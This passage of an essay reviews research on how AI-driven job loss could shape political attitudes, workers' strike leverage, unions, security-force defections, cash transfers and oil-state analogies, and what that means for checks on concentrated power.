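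The fall in support for limits on AI matters more for concentrated power than the shift of a third of a point toward the left. People who used ChatGPT became somewhat more generous toward workers who might lose their jobs, but also less worried about the companies that make AI. Someone could vote for higher spending on retraining without challenging who controls the technology.

*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) acknowledges that people may feel more personal risk as companies adopt AI more widely. Its participants all had ChatGPT accounts, and most people's jobs had hardly changed by the summer of 2023. An accountant who enjoys using a chatbot in an experiment may think differently once her firm needs half as many accountants.

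### Distrust and support for democracy

Granulo and colleagues found that people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to be less satisfied with democracy. That would matter a good deal if dissatisfied people came to prefer a leader without constraints. *Political distrust and preferences for regime type* (Kelly, 2025) suggests that some do, though gradually.

Kelly first compared trust in national governments, parties and parliaments with support for democracy in 83 countries. When trust fell by one standard deviation, support for democracy was only 0.22 points lower a year later on a 100-point scale. But support for democracy changes slowly, so each year's loss largely carries over to the next. If trust stays low, the total eventually reaches

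long-run loss = yearly effect / (1 − share carried over) = 0.22 / (1 − 0.98) = 11 points.

The 11-point total depends heavily on how much of each year's loss carries over to the next. If 97 percent carried over instead of 98 percent, the total would be about 7 points. Kelly also ran models that remove lasting differences between countries, and the same formula gives about 3 to 4.5 points for those, though Kelly warns that such models are less reliable for countries with short records. A lasting fall in trust probably does reduce support for democracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

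Kelly then surveyed 59,366 British people repeatedly. When a person's trust in members of parliament fell, their support for "a strong leader who doesn't bother with parliament or elections" tended to rise. A three-point fall in trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of only about 0.09 points in support on a five-point scale. Earlier trust predicted later support for a strong leader, but earlier support did not predict later trust, which suggests that distrust comes first.

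The last test was an experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans. Some read that politicians are trustworthy, some read that they are not, and the rest read about something unrelated to politics. The message that politicians are untrustworthy had no effect, perhaps because average trust was already only about 3.5 out of 10. The message that they are trustworthy raised trust by 0.38 points and support for democracy by 0.12, and lowered support for authoritarian rule by 0.16, all on scales from 0 to 10. The experiment shows that raising trust can strengthen support for democracy, but it does not directly show that losing trust weakens it.

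Distrust can also protect a democracy. Kelly discusses the political scientist Pippa Norris's idea of "critical citizens", who distrust politicians and want to reform democracy rather than abolish it. The effect probably depends on how widely the distrust spreads. People who distrust one AI company or one minister have a reason to want courts and legislators to watch that company or minister closely, but people who also distrust the courts and legislators may see no point in having them and may prefer a single leader who seems to get things done.

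### What decides the direction

The first explanation people hear for losing their jobs can shape whom they blame for years. Displaced factory workers in Europe and America heard far more about foreigners than about robots. AI companies are easier to identify than the makers of industrial robots, so a politician could plausibly blame them for lost jobs. But anger at these companies would not necessarily make power less concentrated. A politician might use it to pass a law that makes the companies answerable to courts, or, like Ruth's governor, to justify taking them over without any supervision.

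Voters are also limited to the parties available to them. An anxious Canadian who wanted protection for workers could vote for a union-backed party. King and colleagues cite research showing that job insecurity was a major reason Americans voted for Ross Perot, a third-party candidate, in the 1996 presidential election, when neither large party said much about it. According to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, radical-right parties in Eastern Europe are more left-wing on economic questions than those in the west. A worker there who wants generous social spending and dislikes immigration can vote for one party that shares both views, while a similar worker in Western Europe may have to choose between them.

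Established organizations influence which of these choices people make. Catholic associations in Weimar Germany gave poor domestic workers practical help and a reason to stay with their party. Unions may have a similar effect by directing grievances toward employers, a possibility Stanig's team set out to test. If AI weakens unions just as more people need help, a new party or a charismatic leader would face less competition for those people's loyalty.

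People must also see a group as the cause of their trouble before they try to restrain it, and a powerful group has a strong incentive to present itself as a protector. A government might take control of AI in the name of workers and then use it to watch them. An AI company might lobby against taxes while offering free retraining to the people its products displaced. In the British experiment, an average of about half an hour, part of it spent working with ChatGPT, was enough to make people less supportive of limits on AI, which suggests that goodwill could grow easily. Many people may come to depend daily on a product made by the company whose power they would need to oppose.

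## The power to withhold labor and cooperation

Employers and officials can also depend on workers. An AI company needs electricians to build its data centers, an insurer needs the claims examiners it has kept, and a governor who ignores judges needs police who will ignore them too. All these workers have leverage, but how much varies a good deal by job.

### What a strike costs an employer

How much a strike hurts depends on how much output it stops, how long the strikers can hold out, and how cheaply the employer can replace them. If nobody replaces the strikers,

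employer's loss = days × (value of output stopped per day − wages saved per day)

Saved wages count because employers don't normally pay people who are on strike.

A hypothetical payroll company produces output worth $500,000 a day and employs 500 clerks at $200 a day each. If all the clerks strike, 40 percent of the output stops. The company loses $200,000 a day in output but saves $100,000 in wages, so the strike costs it $100,000 a day. The union's strike fund lasts 60 working days, by which time the company would have lost $6 million.

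The clerks are striking until the company turns down a government contract to report which workers donate to opposition groups through their paychecks. The contract would bring the company $4 million in profit. If the company believes the clerks can last 60 days, it will expect to lose less money by refusing the contract than by fighting the strike.

A few years later, AI does most of the work, the company has 50 clerks, and a strike stops 5 percent of its output. Each day the company now loses $25,000 and saves $10,000 in wages, so the strike costs it a net $900,000 over 60 days. The company signs the contract.

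The 50 clerks could still win a raise. An extra $20 a day each would cost the company $500,000 over a contract of 500 working days, which is less than the strike would cost. Workers who keep their jobs after automation may therefore have enough leverage to defend their own pay but lose the ability to make the company give up anything valuable. This matters for concentrated power because the demands that restrain powerful people tend to be expensive.

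AI can also weaken a strike at a company that has not yet started using it. Suppose the 500 clerks still do all the work, but the company could rent a system to do it for $120,000 a day. The company normally wouldn't rent it, because the clerks cost only $100,000 a day. During a strike, it could rent the system and save the clerks' pay, so the strike would cost it only $20,000 a day.

| Who strikes | Output stopped per day | Wages saved per day | Cost of substitute per day | Company's loss over 60 days |
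|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clerks, no substitute | $200,000 | $100,000 | none | $6.0 million |
| 500 clerks, AI available to rent | none | $100,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 50 clerks, AI does most of the work | $25,000 | $10,000 | none | $0.9 million |
| 5 payment officers, no substitute | $400,000 | $2,000 | none | $23.9 million |

The arithmetic leaves out the permanent loss of customers, which can be the largest cost of a long strike, but it shows why insecurity and replacement weaken strikes in different ways.

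Insecurity mostly reduces the number of days workers can strike. If the 500 clerks had no strike fund and only enough savings to last 20 days, they could cost the company $2 million, half of what the contract is worth. Fear also reduces the number of strikers. A clerk on a six-month contract may keep working because she expects the company not to renew it if she strikes, and a permanent clerk may keep working because a strike would give the company a reason to try the software. A bigger strike fund, decent benefits or a law against dismissing strikers would help with these problems.

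None of that would help if AI did all of the company's work. Like Marta, the 500 former clerks could live on a dividend and hold out indefinitely, but refusing to work would not stop any of the company's output.

### Strikebreakers

Employers replaced strikers long before they could use software to do it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the early American labor movement, because federal agents in the 1880s tried to investigate every strike in the country and interviewed both sides. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) uses these records to study 4,528 strikes between 1881 and 1886, in 21 industries and 17 northeastern and midwestern states.

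Workers won at least some of their demands in about 53 percent of strikes, and employers brought in replacements in about 40 percent. The table shows the average change in the chance of at least partial success, holding constant the strike's length and aims, the workers' wages and other characteristics.

| Feature of the strike | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| A union backed it | +14 points |
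| Fewer than 98 percent of the workforce joined | −8 points |
| Fewer than half of the workforce joined | −11 points |
| The employer hired replacements | −33 points |

Replacement workers hurt strikes about as much as all the forms of solidarity helped them. It made no difference whether the replacements came from the same town or from far away.

Some of the 33 points probably reflects employers' choices about where to hire replacements. They would be most likely to do so where the work was easy to learn and many people needed jobs, and strikers in such places were already in a weak position. Holding wages constant, as a rough measure of skill, only partly corrects for this.

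In Isaac and colleagues' account, much as in the table for the payroll company, employers gain by hiring replacements when they cost less than the strike and the strikers' demands combined. Higher replacement costs therefore protected strikers. Employers at isolated mines used replacements less than employers elsewhere, possibly because bringing people in was expensive. Software costs about the same to use in a remote town as in a city, although it can't yet do much coal mining by itself.

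Replacements could also change their minds. In 1881 the owners of a foundry in Newark recruited 50 men in New York City. When the men arrived and learned that they were there to break a strike, they refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the trip. In Chicago, a mayor sympathetic to labor kept the police from attacking strikers, so they could argue with replacements at the gate or intimidate them. Hiring replacements reduced a strike's chance of success by about 21 percentage points in Chicago, compared with 35 in New York, where the police clubbed strikers and sometimes did their jobs.

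AI removes most of these chances. Strikers have nobody at the gate to persuade or shame, and whether the system would refuse depends on how its developer trained it. They would have to appeal instead to the people who install and maintain it, who are few and may work in another country.

### Choke points

The last row of the payroll company's table shows a group whose leverage grows with automation. Suppose banking rules require one of five licensed officers to approve each day's payments. AI has taken over nearly everything else, so 80 percent of the company's output now depends on their approval. If all five stop work, the company loses almost $24 million in 60 days, four times what 500 clerks could once have cost it by doing the same.

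Withholding labor gives workers power only while nobody else can do the job at short notice and the work can't wait. A payroll company can't let work pile up because wages are due on a fixed day, but an insurer might leave claims unexamined for a month and lose little.

The company could also buy off the five officers cheaply. Doubling their pay would cost $2,000 a day, or $1 million over 500 working days. It could train ten more officers or lobby the regulator to drop the rule. A government that wanted the list of donors could threaten five people far more easily than 500. The officers may not object to the list. Whether anyone blocks it now depends on the consciences of five people rather than the views of 500 fairly ordinary clerks.

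Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, distinguish structural power, which comes from a person's place in the economy, from associational power, which comes from members, money and the ability to coordinate. Workers have more structural power when they work at choke points in supply chains, when unemployment is low, and when their skills are scarce. A union with few members could still do a great deal in a crisis if those members had structural power.

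Forecasts that technology will end workers' power to withhold labor have a poor record. In 1932 George Barnett, the president of the American Economic Association, blamed the decline of American unions mainly on changing occupations and "technological revolutions" (quoted in Nahmias 2021). Membership of the American Federation of Labor fell from 5 million in 1919 to 3 million in 1933. But by the middle of the century about 35 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union.

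The new factories had created choke points. In the winter of 1936–37, General Motors workers stopped work and occupied a few plants in Flint, Michigan, including one that held the dies for stamping car bodies. Production across the company collapsed, though only a small part of its workforce was on strike. General Motors could not bring in replacements while the strikers were inside, and the governor declined to have the National Guard evict the strikers. After 44 days, the company recognized their union.

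AI will also create choke points, such as chip factories, power connections and the staff who keep the systems running. Barnett's mistake is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that workers will have no leverage left. But it is weaker evidence if AI can learn the new jobs as well as the old ones, because the machines of the 1930s still needed hundreds of thousands of people to run them.

### Workers and the spread of democracy

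A strike against one employer is very different from a check on rulers. *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), by the sociologist Adaner Usmani, is the fullest test of the claim that such strikes help citizens check rulers.

Usmani notes that rich people influence governments without having to organize, because a government needs a healthy economy and anyone who decides where to invest can harm it alone. Poor people have only their work to withhold, and one person's absence rarely matters, so they have to act together. How much harm they can do depends on the jobs they hold. Economic development moved people from scattered farms into mines, railways and large factories, where they could organize more easily and their work was harder to do without. Usmani argues that the poor were able to win democracy from the rich as the gap in disruptive power between them narrowed.

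Usmani measured disruptive power by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where unions have traditionally been strong. In data from dozens of countries over about 150 years, countries became more democratic as this share rose, other things being equal. In a summary for the blog Marxist Sociology, Usmani names the growth of this capacity and the decline of large landowners as the two most consistent and powerful explanations for democratization. Having democratic neighbors, a more educated population and, surprisingly, more inequality also went with democratization, but less reliably.

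The measure counts jobs, so it does not directly show whether those workers ever threatened anyone. Industrial jobs also tend to arrive with cities, newspapers and literacy, and statistical controls cannot fully separate the effects of each.

The measure leaves out office work, so AI could displace millions of accountants and programmers without changing it. The share of jobs in the industries he counts has been falling in rich countries for decades. His finding that democracy spread as industrial work grew doesn't imply that democracy must shrink as that work disappears.

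In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a regime from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to end in democracy, even after accounting for other explanations. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. Their summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), compares two of the Arab uprisings. Organized labor was part of a broad coalition in Tunisia, where democracy followed, while Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals and the country returned to autocracy. Workers displaced by AI would, for now, be more like the urban professionals in Egypt.

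Industrial workers might have succeeded because they could stop the economy or because they had unions and parties behind them. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017), in *Striking it Free?*, argue that national trade unions provide both economic leverage and organization. Union members do work that the state partly depends on, and the unions' local branches and national structure make a campaign hard to crush. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell found that campaigns of civil resistance (organized nonviolent struggle) were more likely to win major concessions soon and less likely to fail when national unions took part. Countries where unions took part were also more likely to become democratic afterward.

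The size of a campaign predicted only quick success. Large campaigns were no less likely to fail and no more likely to lead to democracy. This is consistent with leverage mattering more than numbers, and it suggests that a very large crowd of people without jobs may not achieve as much as a smaller one that includes dockers and power station staff. But unions may also join campaigns that already look likely to win, and strong national unions tend to exist in countries that already have some freedom.

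Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022), in *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy*, complicate the case for leverage. They studied resistance campaigns in Africa from 1990 to 2015 and found more democracy two to three years later where unions, professional associations or religious bodies had taken part. Political parties made less difference, and in some analyses their participation was associated with less democracy. Pinckney and colleagues argue that a party that wins office has less reason to limit its power, while a church or union still wants protection from whoever governs. In Zambia, the union federation helped a party led by its former head win power in 1991, but the new government soon turned against the federation.

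Churches cannot halt an economy, so if they help democracy as unions do, some of the unions' effect must come from trust, regular meetings and independence from the government. Workers could in principle keep these after losing their jobs.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted defections only when orders broke down on a large scale within the security forces, excluding routine desertions.

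Among campaigns that the government met with violence, defections multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by about 4.4. If one such campaign succeeded for every three that failed when soldiers obeyed, defections would raise the success rate from 25 percent to about 60 percent, ignoring partial successes. For nonviolent campaigns alone, defections multiplied the ratio by about 46, which would raise a 50 percent success rate to about 98 percent. But that estimate is based on only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be very different. For violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference.

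Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more often when protesters were peaceful, but the effect was not statistically significant. They also could not establish that defections cause success, because their data describe each campaign at its peak and don't show the order of events. Soldiers may defect because they see that the campaign is already winning.

The data also have gaps. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-examined the best-known conclusion drawn from them, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns that failed early are easy to overlook. A search of South America found 13 missing campaigns, 11 of them nonviolent, and only 3 of those 11 had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. The missing campaigns are probably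 less of a threat to the finding about defections. The police mostly obeyed in campaigns that they crushed in the first week, so including those campaigns would tend to strengthen the link between obedience and failure.

Soldiers and police can withhold cooperation without openly refusing orders. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members got inside and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out orders half-heartedly. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called a general strike, which Ahlquist and Ntounias say helped turn back the coup, although parliament had voted before a strike could do much damage.

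Officials have slowed rulers in similar ways, but there is less evidence about them. Stephan and Chenoweth left civil servants out of their measure. They note that in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalties without any mass defection by the security forces.

A ruler with automated weapons and software in place of clerks would need the cooperation of far fewer people, like the payroll company after automation. Some people, such as the engineers who keep the systems running, could still refuse, and their refusal might be decisive. But a government that needs 100,000 police has to recruit from the whole population, including people with relatives among the protesters, while one that needs 300 engineers can choose loyal supporters and pay them very well.

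### Democracy without a strike

Many countries became democratic without anything like a general strike. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 to see whether conflict over the distribution of wealth, with pressure from below, had driven it. Under a deliberately generous definition, such conflict had driven 55 to 58 percent of them. The share fell to 48 and then 42 percent when they counted only transitions that met a higher standard of democracy.

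In the rest, foreign powers forced the change, rival members of the elite saw an advantage in it, or rulers gave up power because they expected to design the new institutions in their own favor. Conflict between rich and poor mattered even less when democracies collapsed, explaining fewer than a third of those cases. More often the military or another part of the elite seized power, and in several cases a populist leader did so while promising more redistribution.

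This is a serious problem for the view that popular pressure is what produces democracy, and a smaller one for the view that it is one important route there. The period was also unusual because the decline of the Soviet Union removed support from dictators on both sides of the Cold War, which made change possible in countries where workers were weak.

*Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (Kurzman and Leahey, 2004) gives educated people much of the credit for democratization. Before the First World War, people who called themselves intellectuals led pro-democracy revolutions in Russia, Iran, the Ottoman Empire, Portugal, Mexico and China, and supplied much of their organization. In the later period, statistics from nondemocratic countries showed that those with a larger share of adults with higher education in 1988 democratized more between 1989 and 1996.

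Intellectuals have little leverage from withholding their labor, because a strike by them would disrupt little. Kurzman and Leahey found significant effects for their measures of the working class and the middle class as well as for the size of the intellectual class, and they accept that there are several routes to democracy. They also treat the emergence of democracy and its survival as separate processes. This distinction limits how far all of this literature applies to AI, because most people who worry about AI live in countries that are already democratic and want to know what would keep them that way.

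In established democracies, voters remove governments and courts overrule ministers every year without anyone going on strike. If these institutions can constrain those in power by themselves, workers' loss of leverage might matter very little.

But institutions may work because people have leverage they rarely need to use. Suppose a court orders Ruth's governor to give back the insurers he seized. The judges have no police of their own, so they rely on treasury clerks to stop paying the governor's appointees, officers to escort those appointees from the building, and the insurers' staff to refuse to work for them. The governor knows this and probably complies before any of it happens. If software makes the payments on his instructions and a few loyal technicians run the insurers, he can ignore the judges at much less risk.

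This backing is sometimes visible. In Tunisia in 2013, the main union federation organized general strikes after assassins had killed two left-wing politicians and the transition to democracy was close to collapse. When the presidential guard attempted a coup during Burkina Faso's transition in 2015, the unions called a general strike at once and drew on their local contacts to bring people out nationwide, according to the Peace Science Digest. *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (Kadivar 2018) followed 112 young democracies in 80 countries and found that those that grew out of mass mobilization were more likely to survive than those that began quietly.

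Public pressure can also work through political institutions. Aidt and Franck tested whether the threat of revolution helped bring about Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. They found that constituencies close to the farm laborers' riots of 1830–31 elected more supporters of reform, an influence that would not be apparent from the parliamentary record alone.

These cases make it believable that institutions rest partly on leverage, but they come from new democracies or from countries that were not yet democratic. In older democracies, officials may obey courts out of habit, professional pride, fear of prosecution or concern about the next election. It is hard to measure how much leverage contributes, because no strike takes place when the threat of one is enough. Researchers could look for countries where workers' power has fallen substantially and check whether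 their governments have begun to defy courts more often.

Ahlquist and Ntounias found no correlation across rich democracies between the strength of unions and the vote for antidemocratic parties. In the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, blue-collar union members were as willing as other blue-collar workers to vote for such parties. They also examined 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments dismantled democratic checks. Existing unions were not key to the resistance in any of them, and in Poland some became part of the governing coalition.

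The reason may be that unions no longer have much structural power. Fewer than 6 percent of American private-sector workers now belong to a union, and strikes have become rarer across the rich world since the 1990s. Unions rely more on rights they won when they were stronger, such as laws that extend their agreements to non-members. They therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with a government that can take those rights away, especially one that employs many of their members.

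This can support either side of the argument. AI may not weaken organized labor's power much further, because labor was already a weak check on governments before ChatGPT. Or the 11 cases may show what happens to democracies once that check has weakened. Ahlquist and Ntounias don't try to settle whether the decline of unions caused the erosion of democracy, and they concede that the erosion might have been worse without the unions.

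### What unions have done about AI

Some of the clearest examples of workers using their leverage to limit AI come from jobs that are hard to fill at short notice. Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements, and ratified a new contract a year later. It requires consent and disclosure before a company uses a performer's digital replica, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Otherwise, a studio could continue production with replicas of the striking performers.

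Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts shut their ports for three days in October 2024. They settled their dispute over pay first, then the one over automation in January 2025, with a contract that protects their jobs against fully automated terminals. They had the same advantages as Tomas, the crane operator. The journalists' union at the news company Politico relied on its contract instead of striking. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that management had broken the contract's AI terms when it introduced new tools.

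These victories protect particular groups of workers but don't limit AI companies' power in the wider economy, and American unions as a whole have not tried to do so. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, explains that the movement is divided, mainly over data centers. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction was down nearly 8 percent in June 2026 from a year earlier, while spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. The boom has provided badly needed jobs for electricians, plumbers and carpenters, who are often well paid by the hour but can't count on steady work. One local branch of the electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

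The building unions have in turn supported the AI industry. A coalition of 14 of them announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, and in April an agreement covering the construction of a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. Unions that build data centers have led opposition to state and national proposals to pause their construction. The American Federation of Teachers, whose members do not build data centers, also opposes a national pause, and it has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a program to train teachers to use AI.

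Other unions disagree in public. In August a political coordinator for the Northern Virginia electricians argued in the *New York Times* that people who enjoy streaming films and talking to chatbots should support data centers. The president of a union of office workers replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. His members are among those whose jobs AI threatens most directly, but they have far less power than the electricians to stop a data center from opening.

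If building workers refused to work on a tenth of data center construction, they would hold up about $650 million of work a month at July's rate, in an industry where companies race to finish first. This may give them more leverage over the AI companies than any other group of American workers now has. They have used it to get more of the work. This makes sense for them, because they would bear the whole cost of a strike while other people got most of the benefit. Much as employers in the 1880s recruited one group of workers to do another's jobs, AI companies can now pay building workers well to help build machines that may do other people's jobs.

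So far, voters have done more than strikers to slow AI companies down. About 7 in 10 Americans oppose having an AI data center built near them, and campaigns against data centers succeeded at the ballot in the November 2026 midterms. This is evidence that elections can restrain powerful firms without help from strikes, at least on questions that local voters can decide.

The electricians' leverage over the companies will also shrink when construction ends, because a data center needs far fewer people to run than to build. The clerical workers who want their help would need it before then.

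## Living on transfers instead of wages

Suppose Ruth's governor takes over the insurers and pays every dismissed worker the pension he promised. Ruth can pay her rent again, afford the bus to a protest and stop spending her mornings on job applications. But her whole income now comes from the governor, who ignores judges and could stop paying her next month.

Public money that replaces wages relieves hardship, which should help people resist concentrated power, but it also makes them depend on whoever pays, which may hold them back.

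The model of revolt by Acemoglu and colleagues can show how much the terms of a payment matter. Someone who lives on a payment, *T*, has no wage to lose. If the government stops paying anyone who joins a revolt, *T* takes the place of the wage in the model. With *b* still the benefit of a successful revolt, *c* the cost of joining and *p* the chance of success, she should join when

*p* > (*T* + *c*) / *b*

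If the payment continues whatever she does, it drops out of the comparison, and she should join when

*p* > *c* / *b*

Suppose a citizen would gain 16 if resistance succeeded, resisting costs her 1, and she receives a payment of 4. She would need to see a 31 percent chance of success if she could lose the payment by resisting, and about 6 percent if she could not. Raising the payment to 7 raises the first figure to 50 percent and leaves the second unchanged. In this model, a government that can withdraw a payment gets more obedience by making it more generous. The formula leaves out relief from hardship, which depends on the size of the payment whether or not the government can withdraw it.

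### Extra income and political participation

Researchers know more about how cash transfers relieve hardship than about how depending on them affects people. In one American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Elizabeth Rhodes, who leads the project, told Onello that Sam Altman had originally wanted ways to soften job losses caused by AI (*Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*). The participants lived in Illinois and Texas, and their household incomes averaged $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The larger payments therefore equaled about 40 percent of the average household's income.

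*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the transfers had no effect on political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the usual gap in turnout between people with higher and lower incomes. These results contradict the civic voluntarism model's prediction that money helps people take part in politics, at least for money received for three years in adulthood.

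Recipients did become slightly warmer toward their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood judge politicians more kindly. In interviews, almost all recipients said the payments had not changed their political activity. One woman started going to political events after she made a politically active friend while volunteering at a clinic, much as Cansu marched because of her friends.

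*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) examines payments that began in the 1990s and had no end date. Researchers were already following children in rural North Carolina when a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation. The tribe paid part of the profits to every adult member, whether or not they worked, averaging about $4,700 a year. Other families in the area did not receive the payments, so the researchers could compare changes in the two groups. They used official records to see who voted.

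The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, however poor they had been. But children from poorer families, who were 13 to 17 when the payments began, were 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. Akee and colleagues found some evidence that the money helped these children finish high school on time. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), concludes that people acquire much of what leads them to vote long before they are old enough to vote.

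If this holds for families who lose work to AI, payments might raise a 45-year-old auditor's political activity only a little, but his daughter's much more. A government that waited ten years to replace lost wages would then miss the period when the money could have helped the children most. However, the study covers one tribe in one rural area, and its members had an unusual relationship with the payer because they owned the casino.

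### When officials can stop the money

A Finnish trial comes closer to testing dependence, because it changed the terms of a payment more than the amount. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, studied 2,000 unemployed people whom the government chose at random in 2017 to receive €560 a month for two years. This was about what they would have received in unemployment benefits, but they kept it even if they stopped looking for work or found a job. The 173,222 people in the comparison group could lose their benefits if they didn't follow a plan agreed with the employment office.

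Hirvonen and colleagues had voting records for 655 of the recipients. In the April 2017 local elections, 36 percent of the comparison group voted, and turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher. That is only about 19 extra voters, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. The effect was clearer among people whose age, education and other characteristics suggested they were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote. In this group, recipients' turnout was 6.5 points higher in 2017 and still 4.9 points higher in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended.

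| Who received the money | Payment | Who paid | Effect on voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income Americans | $1,000 a month for three years | A nonprofit | None found |
| Cherokee parents | About $4,700 a year | Their tribe | None found |
| Their children, in poorer families | Raised in a household that received the payments | Their tribe | +8 to 20 points as adults |
| Unemployed Finns | €560 a month, in place of benefits with conditions | The government | +2.9 points (could be chance) |

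Extra money does not seem to explain the Finnish result. People who found jobs kept the €560 on top of their wages, so they gained the most income, but their turnout did not rise. Turnout rose by 5.4 percentage points among those who were out of work for more than nine months of 2017 and so had roughly the same income as before. The difference between these groups could be due to chance. In a survey near the end of the trial, recipients reported more trust in parliament and politicians than the comparison group did, and felt more able to influence society, though only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group responded.

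The practical change was fairly small. Employment offices issued sanction notices to 8 percent of the comparison group, who could still claim housing and other assistance. If removing the threat of sanctions led some people to vote again, the threat may have been keeping them from voting. Older American research cited by Hirvonen and colleagues is consistent with this. Joe Soss found that people on the main cash benefit for poor families voted less because dealing with the welfare office had convinced them that government did not listen. Their pride in having learned to work the system did not make them more politically active.

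This may help explain why Girardi found that generous unemployment benefits made no difference to whether insecure people protested. Measures of generosity cover how much a benefit pays and for how long, but not how caseworkers treat claimants.

None of these payers tried to influence how people voted. Evidence is mixed on whether benefits win votes when a government does get the credit. Ana De La O's 2013 study looked at a Mexican program that paid poor families to send their children to school and clinics. It found that the governing party won more votes in villages that had joined early. In 2020 Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera corrected errors in the data and found no such effect.

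There is clearer evidence of punishment. When Venezuelans petitioned for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez, a legislator who supported him published the signers' names. *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues, matched the list to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent and their employment by 1.3 percentage points after the list was published. The study shows that a government can use such a list, but because signers lost wages and jobs rather than benefits, it only suggests what a government might do with one if most people lived on its payments.

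In Venezuela, the list had that effect only because thousands of managers and officials took part. An automated payment agency could check the same list against its records overnight, without clerks who might refuse.

### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Several writers on AI use rentier states as a model for predicting how governments would treat citizens they no longer need as workers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine agree with Kulveit and colleagues that governments would have less reason to invest in citizens once AI replaced them as a source of revenue. Drago and Laine add that citizens would then depend on the charity of whoever controlled the AI.

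Drago and Laine suggest watching for the curse by tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had taken hold if rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil.

Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their citizens, however. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In *Position*, a paper that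 proposes a tax on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. This supports the argument about leverage, since it means the sultan treated Omanis well only because they posed a threat. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a state with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and defend itself with drones. Omanis also became healthier without gaining the power to vote out the sultan, so their case is better evidence about hardship than about power.

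The best-known evidence on power comes from Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, who used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that exported more oil were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exporters of crops did not. Ross found some support for three explanations:

- Governments with oil money keep taxes low and hand out favors, so fewer people demand a say.
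- They can afford more police and soldiers.
- Oil makes a country richer without moving people into the education and jobs that usually accompany democracy.

An AI boom could plausibly do all three. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because a state that was already badly governed may have had little chance to develop any industry except oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing government reliance on oil and mineral revenue did not generally make a country less democratic.

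Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy had changed during the long period studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so governments had less to spend on favors or police. Governments then took control of the industry. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the data and found that oil had hindered democracy only since then.

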